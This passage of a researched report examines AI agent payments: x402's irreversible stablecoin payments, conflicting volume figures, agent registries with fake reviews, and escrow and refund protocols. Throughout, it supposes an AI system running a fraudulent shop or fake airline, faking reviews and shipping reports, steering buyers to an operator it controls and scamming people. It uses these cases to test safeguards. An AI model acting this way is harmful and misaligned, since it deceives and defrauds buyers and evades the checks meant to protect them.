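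The company usually knows nothing about its customers, either. With x402, an agent can pay from a new blockchain wallet without opening an account. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, found that the median time between a wallet first receiving money and making its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. A seller can't judge a customer from 18 minutes of history, but it has less need to if the payment is final.

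Many of these arguments come from companies that profit from such payments. Coinbase created x402 and earns fees from Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments. KPMG's *The next era of payments* recommends x402 for very small payments and for customers without accounts, and KPMG sells advice to the firms it urges to act early. Dune's *Market Data Feeds* describes the growth of agent payments while offering to sell agents blockchain data by the query.

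Their case for low fees is stronger than their case for finality. A seller can keep card fees down by asking a customer to prepay $20 by card and deducting three cents per search, though the customer could still dispute the $20. x402 also lets a seller collect many small payments in one transaction. Finality's only unique benefit is protecting sellers from customers who use the product and then take their money back.

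### How an x402 payment becomes final

When an agent asks for a paid web resource, the seller's server replies with a price. Under x402's "exact" scheme, the agent signs an authorization for that amount and repeats its request. A third party, called a facilitator, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain, and the server sends the resource. This is a push payment, and nobody can reverse it once it has gone through, as *Agentic Settlement Protocol* notes. To give a refund, the seller has to send a new payment.

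Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto*, reports that USDC settles 98.8 percent of AI agent payments, a figure that presumably excludes card payments. Circle, which issues USDC, could therefore freeze most of this money, but only while the recipient still held it as USDC.

Finality protects the seller better than the buyer, who may pay and receive nothing. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* cites a security analysis that found ways for a buyer to pay without getting the resource under the exact scheme, and ways to get it without paying.

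A cheated buyer may also struggle to prove what the seller promised. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the blockchain records only a transfer of USDC, not the exchange between the agent and the server. To prove what was promised, the buyer would need the agent's logs or the seller's records.

### How much money moves through x402

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base in the 16 months to September 2026, up from about 1,500 by mid-2025. More than 87 percent were for ten cents or less. FintecDaily puts the total for all blockchains at more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, an average of about 30 cents.

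Other counts are hard to reconcile with these. KPMG gives 161 million payments and $43.6 million as of February 2026. Dune gives about 144 million payments and $35 million since launch, but puts daily volume at only $30,000 to $50,000 at the time of writing. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports 75 million payments worth $24 million over 30 days in July, or $800,000 a day.

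| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Total as of February 2026 | 161 million | $43.6 million |
| Dune | Total since launch, undated | 144 million | $35 million |
| iProUP | 30 days in July 2026 | 75 million | $24 million |
| Chainalysis, Base only | 16 months to September 2026 | Over 138 million | Not given |
| FintecDaily, all blockchains | Total to about September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |

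The July figure is probably too high or out of date. The value of all payments rose by about $6.4 million between the February total and the September one, or roughly $30,000 a day, which matches the low end of Dune's range. The comparison is rough because the sources may count differently. As Xiong and colleagues explain, an x402 payment looks on the blockchain like any other USDC transfer made with the same kind of signed authorization, so a count of all such transfers could include payments unrelated to x402.

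Demand may also be weaker than the totals suggest. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarizes a June meeting that the law firm sponsored and Vanderbilt Law School co-hosted. According to the opening presentation, x402 had handled more than 150 million payments, but volumes had "materially tapered off". This raised the question of whether people had used x402 early on because they were rewarded for it. The notes give no volumes and identify no incentives, so they support doubts about the totals but do not show how much of the activity was artificial.

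Speculation explains part of the early growth. Chainalysis traced a sharp rise in payments to the launch of a token called PING, according to the crypto.news article *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. Activity fell when interest in the token faded, but stayed well above its earlier level.

Millions of blockchain payments can also add up to very little money. CoinGape's *XRP Ledger Sets Milestone* reports about 10.9 million x402 payments on the XRP Ledger, a blockchain promoted by the company Ripple. Together they moved 6,610 XRP and 9,870 of Ripple's dollar stablecoins. With XRP near $1.50, that is less than $20,000, or about a fifth of a cent per payment.

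Chainalysis sees better evidence of lasting use in wallets that people refill. Of the wallets first funded in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6 percent received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3 percent of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. But the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* notes that this calculation covers only wallets that paid on at least two days, so it leaves out people who tried x402 once and stopped. Someone collecting rewards for making payments would also refill a wallet.

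Whether refunds are practical depends more on the size of the payments. According to crypto.news, payments above $1 made up about 49 percent of the value moved through x402 in 2025 and roughly 95 percent by early 2026. If the later share applied to the whole $50 million, payments of $1 or less would account for $2.5 million. The argument that a payment is too small to be worth disputing therefore applies to most x402 payments but very little of the money.

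### What registered agents receive

The ERC-8004 protocol lets people register AI agents on a blockchain and lets customers leave feedback on them. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain from the protocol's launch in early 2026 to May 13. They also examined x402 payments to the agents' wallets.

The study found 173,473 registrations but far fewer working agents. Only 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

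Most of the agents that received any money received very little. On Base, the median agent with at least one identifiable payment had received $0.70, and the average was $16.74. Some agents will have earned more than this, because Xiong and colleagues left out payments that went through escrow or to wallets shared by several agents. Still, an AI system that needed thousands of dollars for computing would have to receive far more than the typical agent in this study.

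Customers paid agents in two ways. In direct settlement, the customer's USDC went straight to the agent's wallet, and the agent could spend it immediately. In escrow settlement, the payment went into a shared smart contract run under the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system from the crypto project Virtuals. The agent did the work, and the customer could have an evaluator check it. The contract paid the agent, minus fees, if the job succeeded, and returned the money to the customer if it failed or expired.

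Of the 122,798 feedback records on Base, only 669 included an x402 payment number, and 668 of those payments went to the Virtuals escrow. These records show that agents do use escrow, but not what share of x402 payments go through it. The share could be considerable, since Dune names Virtuals as one of two projects behind most recent x402 activity.

A buyer who pays directly has to decide beforehand whether to trust the seller, and reviews are a poor guide. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one fake review, costing about a quarter of a cent on Base, could raise the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. They linked 90.6 percent of Base's reviewers to groups of wallets that appeared to share a source of funds. The protocol doesn't allow owners to review their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. An AI system running a dishonest shop could therefore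 use fake reviews to get a high score, and spend less on them than it earned from its first sale.

Escrow can also make an agent harder to identify. In this dataset, the addresses at which the Virtuals contract pays sellers never matched the wallets registered under ERC-8004. An investigator who found such an address would still need other evidence to connect it to a registered agent.

### Agent payments on card networks

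Comparable figures for card purchases by agents do not appear to be public. A card network can count the payments that use its tokens for agents, but it may not recognize a payment in which an agent enters its owner's card number. As with the incidents described earlier, crypto payments may look more important than they are because outsiders can count them.

The available evidence on cards concerns new products rather than sales. Dune reports that Visa has released a test version of a tool that lets agents pay by card from a command line, and has written a card version of the Machine Payments Protocol, Stripe and Tempo's rival to x402. According to Clifford Chance, OpenAI withdrew its instant checkout pilot, which had let people buy from shops inside ChatGPT.

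Card networks are also supporting both final and reversible payments. Visa and Mastercard belong to the foundation that oversees x402, while their own agent products keep ordinary dispute rights, with the limits on unauthorized purchases described earlier.

Participants at the June roundtable disagreed about whether agents need stablecoins. Those in one session concluded that traditional payment systems were not designed for what agents are expected to do, and that blockchains were probably necessary. Participants in a later session heard that stablecoins had clear advantages for cross-border payments but less obvious ones where instant bank payments existed. Banks could also make their own money easier for software to use.

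An AI system could benefit from finality whether it receives an instant bank payment or an x402 payment, because the bank payment is nearly as hard to reverse.

### The Commerce Payments Protocol

In 2025, Coinbase and the online shopping company Shopify introduced the Commerce Payments Protocol, which brings much of the card payment sequence to stablecoins. The buyer's money first goes into an escrow contract. A third party, the operator, then tells the contract whether to pay the seller or return the money.

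The protocol has six operations:

| Operation | Who starts it | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | The operator, with the buyer's signature | It moves from the buyer to the escrow for a limited time |
| Capture | The operator | It moves from the escrow to the seller, minus any fee |
| Charge | The operator, with the buyer's signature | It goes through the escrow to the seller in one step |
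| Void | The operator | It returns from the escrow to the buyer |
| Reclaim | The buyer, after the hold expires | It returns from the escrow to the buyer |
| Refund | The operator, after capture | The seller, another merchant account or the operator repays the buyer |

If an agent orders $60 of printed leaflets, the operator authorizes the $60 and waits for the printer to ship them. If the printer cancels, the operator voids the payment. If both the printer and the operator disappear, the buyer can reclaim the $60 without anyone's permission after the hold expires. The printer receives no money before capture, so nobody has to recover any from it.

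After capture, the buyer's position is much closer to a cardholder's. The operator can arrange a refund until a set deadline, but the money may come from the operator instead of the seller. A "charge" has no waiting period, so a dishonest seller would prefer it.

The protocol allows the operator to capture the payment before delivery. It leaves the two sides to decide what counts as delivery, who reports it, and how the payment deadlines fit with the seller's deadlines for holding a room or keeping an item in stock.

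### The Agentic Settlement Protocol

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* tries to fill these gaps. Its authors work for XDC AI, which would operate the system and earn fees from it. The August 2026 draft describes a design and a plan for testing it, but reports no test results.

The design uses three deadlines. The latest is set by the seller's system, such as the time when an airline releases an unpaid seat. The escrow hold must end slightly before that. The issuance deadline is the earliest, and after it passes, the software connecting the escrow to the seller's system does not request a ticket or ship an order.

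In symbols, if *t_issue* is the issuance deadline, *t_h* the end of the escrow hold and *t_e* the seller's own limit, then

*t_issue* + *M* < *t_h* ≤ *t_e* − *δ*

Here *δ* allows for differences between clocks, and *M* is the time the operator needs to complete a capture. The example settings allow 60 seconds to send the transaction, 120 seconds for the blockchain to include it and 30 seconds for clock differences, plus the time to reach finality, for a total of just under five minutes. The gap stops a buyer from reclaiming the money after the airline has issued a ticket but before the operator has captured the payment. If the operator takes longer than planned and the capture fails, it has to pay the seller from its own funds.

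The deadlines mainly protect an honest seller and an honest buyer from bad timing. The protection against a dishonest seller comes from the evidence of delivery and the time a buyer has to challenge it:

- For goods that exist on a blockchain, the contract can check delivery itself, and there is no challenge window.
- For most shipped orders, confirmed appointments and travel, the connecting software signs a record of what the seller's system reported. The buyer has about 24 hours to challenge it.
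- For work at a customer's home, custom orders and invoices, the seller signs its own statement that it delivered, and the buyer has about 72 hours.
- For freelance work and other services where quality is a matter of judgment, the seller gets nothing until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules.

### A ticket purchase in times and amounts

Henry's agent finds a flight for $512.40 on June 1. The airline will hold the seat until 6:00 p.m., so the escrow hold ends at 5:59:30, and the system sets the issuance deadline at 5:54:00.

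At 5:20, Henry's agent signs the authorization and $512.40 moves into escrow. The airline issues the ticket at 5:30, and the operator captures the payment at 5:32. If the airline had not issued a ticket by 5:54, the software would have stopped requesting one. The operator could then have voided the payment, and the agent could have reclaimed the money from 5:59:30 onward.

The draft's example fee is 1.5 percent, or $7.69. Its sample settings for a verified seller also hold 5 percent, or $25.62, in reserve for 30 days and the remaining $479.09 for seven days. Henry can challenge the purchase until 5:32 p.m. on June 2. The airline can withdraw the $479.09 on June 8 and the reserve on July 1.

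Now suppose the airline is a fake run by an AI system, and the ticket doesn't exist. If Henry challenges the charge on June 2 and an arbiter rules for him that day, the refund system still controls the full $504.71 due to the seller. A full refund would take all of that and another $7.69 from the operator's pool, leaving the AI system with nothing.

If the arbiter takes until June 15 and the AI seller has already withdrawn the $479.09, the refund would come from the $25.62 reserve and $486.78 from the operator. Henry would get the same refund, but the AI system would keep nearly all the money, much like a fraudulent shop whose acquirer has already paid it.

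Henry would be worse off if he noticed the fraud only at the airport in August. The challenge window would have closed on June 2. He could still have received a refund until July 1 if the seller's own system approved it, but a fraudulent seller would have no reason to approve one. According to the draft, Henry would keep any legal rights he has outside the protocol. He would still have to find someone to enforce them against.

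The protocol also assumes that the seller's booking or order system reports accurately. A fraudulent shop would control that system and could report every order as shipped. The connecting software's signed record would show only what the shop's system had reported. A buyer could check the tracking number with the delivery company, but might not think to do so within 24 hours of a shipment that should take a week.

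These settings would do little to stop the fraudulent shop in the earlier calculation, which took $1,000 a day for 60 days and delivered nothing. If no one challenged its false shipping reports, the AI system would have $51,850 by day 60, before fees, under a seven-day delay and a 5 percent reserve that the operator releases after 30 days. It had $52,200 in the card example, which used a two-day delay and a 10 percent reserve.

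Other controls could stop the shop sooner. The operator must verify a seller's business, limit how much each seller can receive beyond what the reserve and delayed payouts cover, and set stricter terms for new sellers. It can also suspend a seller's payments while letting buyers reclaim money still in escrow. But the sample limit for uncovered refunds is $250,000, far more than this shop would reach, and the draft gives no figures for new sellers.

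Making the shop wait for the buyer's acceptance, as the rule for freelance work does, would be much more effective, because the shop would receive nothing for orders that buyers refused to accept. But an honest shop would also have to wait for every customer to respond, and some customers would try to keep the goods without accepting them. An arbiter would have to settle these cases, which would bring back much of the dispute cost that sellers wanted to avoid.

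### x402r and Circle's refund proposals

x402r combines the Commerce Payments Protocol with x402. An agent can respond to a price request by placing its money in escrow instead of paying the seller immediately, and different sellers can use different arbiters. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* treats x402r as one of the systems it builds on, but gives no figures for how many sellers use it or how often its arbiters grant refunds.

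Circle proposed a similar arrangement for stablecoin payments in April 2025. Under its Refund Protocol, a smart contract holds a payment for a fixed period. During that time, an arbiter can return the money to an address the payer chose, but cannot take it for itself. The seller can withdraw the money once the period ends.

In September 2025, Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, told the Financial Times that the company was considering whether some fraudulent or disputed transactions could be reversible, though it still wanted settlement to be final. A reversal would be a second payment in the opposite direction, like a card refund, and the first payment would stay on the ledger.

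The Refund Protocol is optional, so ordinary USDC transfers still carry no right of reversal. Adding reversal to USDC itself would have a much larger effect, because it could cover nearly all x402 payments whether or not a seller wanted refunds. It would also remove the finality that attracted many of those sellers.

### Whether escrow would limit an AI seller

A seller cannot use money while it is in escrow, but may have spent or moved a card payment before a chargeback arrives. For the same sale, an escrow that waits for proof of delivery could therefore limit a dishonest AI system more than a card payment does, even though the buyer has less time to complain.

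This advantage applies mainly to sales. An AI system that steals the key to someone's wallet can send itself the tokens without using escrow. If it persuades a person to send money to a supposed relative, it can ask for an ordinary transfer. Escrow would not help Dana either, because the honest cloud company delivers the servers her agent ordered, and the operator then captures the payment.

A dishonest seller can also avoid escrow by accepting only x402's exact scheme. It could offer a 10 percent discount for immediate payment, and an agent told to find the lowest price might accept. If a buyer insisted on escrow, the seller could suggest an operator that it secretly controlled, which could capture the money as soon as it arrived. The contract would have worked as designed, but the buyer would have to ask that same operator for a refund.

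An independent operator makes this harder but, as in card disputes, the operator has to judge evidence that an AI system may have fabricated. An arbiter that charged $20 per case would be useless for a $5 purchase, and an automated arbiter might be easier to fool.

### Does agent commerce lose a safeguard or rebuild it?

Those who worry about final payments can point to x402's "exact" scheme, which removes the issuer, the dispute procedure, and the acquirer, which would have had a reason to check sellers. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* cites a survey of blockchain payments between agents that found no reversibility in the systems then in use.

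The opposing view is that companies removed refunds for purchases that never needed them and are now adding them back where they matter. A three-cent database search never had an effective dispute procedure, since few people would spend ten minutes reclaiming three cents. Coinbase's conduct supports this view, since it helped create both x402 and the Commerce Payments Protocol in the same year. Some agents, such as those paid through the Virtuals escrow, already receive money only after doing the work.

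Each view is right about part of the market, but the evidence for rebuilding is mostly designs. We can't tell how far the rebuilding has gone without data on how much of the money passes through escrow, how often buyers get refunds and who pays for them.

Of the proposed systems, the Commerce Payments Protocol restores the card system's hold and refund, but not the acquirer's duty to cover a seller's losses. The Agentic Settlement Protocol adds an operator that promises to cover refunds up to a limit, so the operator must verify sellers, delay their payouts and charge for the risk. It does much the same work as an acquirer, for a fee of 1.5 percent. Sellers who chose x402 to avoid such checks may not want to use the protocol.

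Buyers can influence this because an agent's wallet can refuse a payment before it becomes final. An owner could allow final payments of up to $1 and require an independent escrow for anything larger. If payments were distributed as they were in early 2026, escrow would cover about 95 percent of the money, and the smallest purchases would be as quick as before. A dishonest seller could avoid escrow by splitting a $50 sale into 50 payments of $1, so the owner would also need to limit how much the agent could pay each seller in a day. That limit would fail if the seller used 50 wallets and the agent's wallet could not link them.
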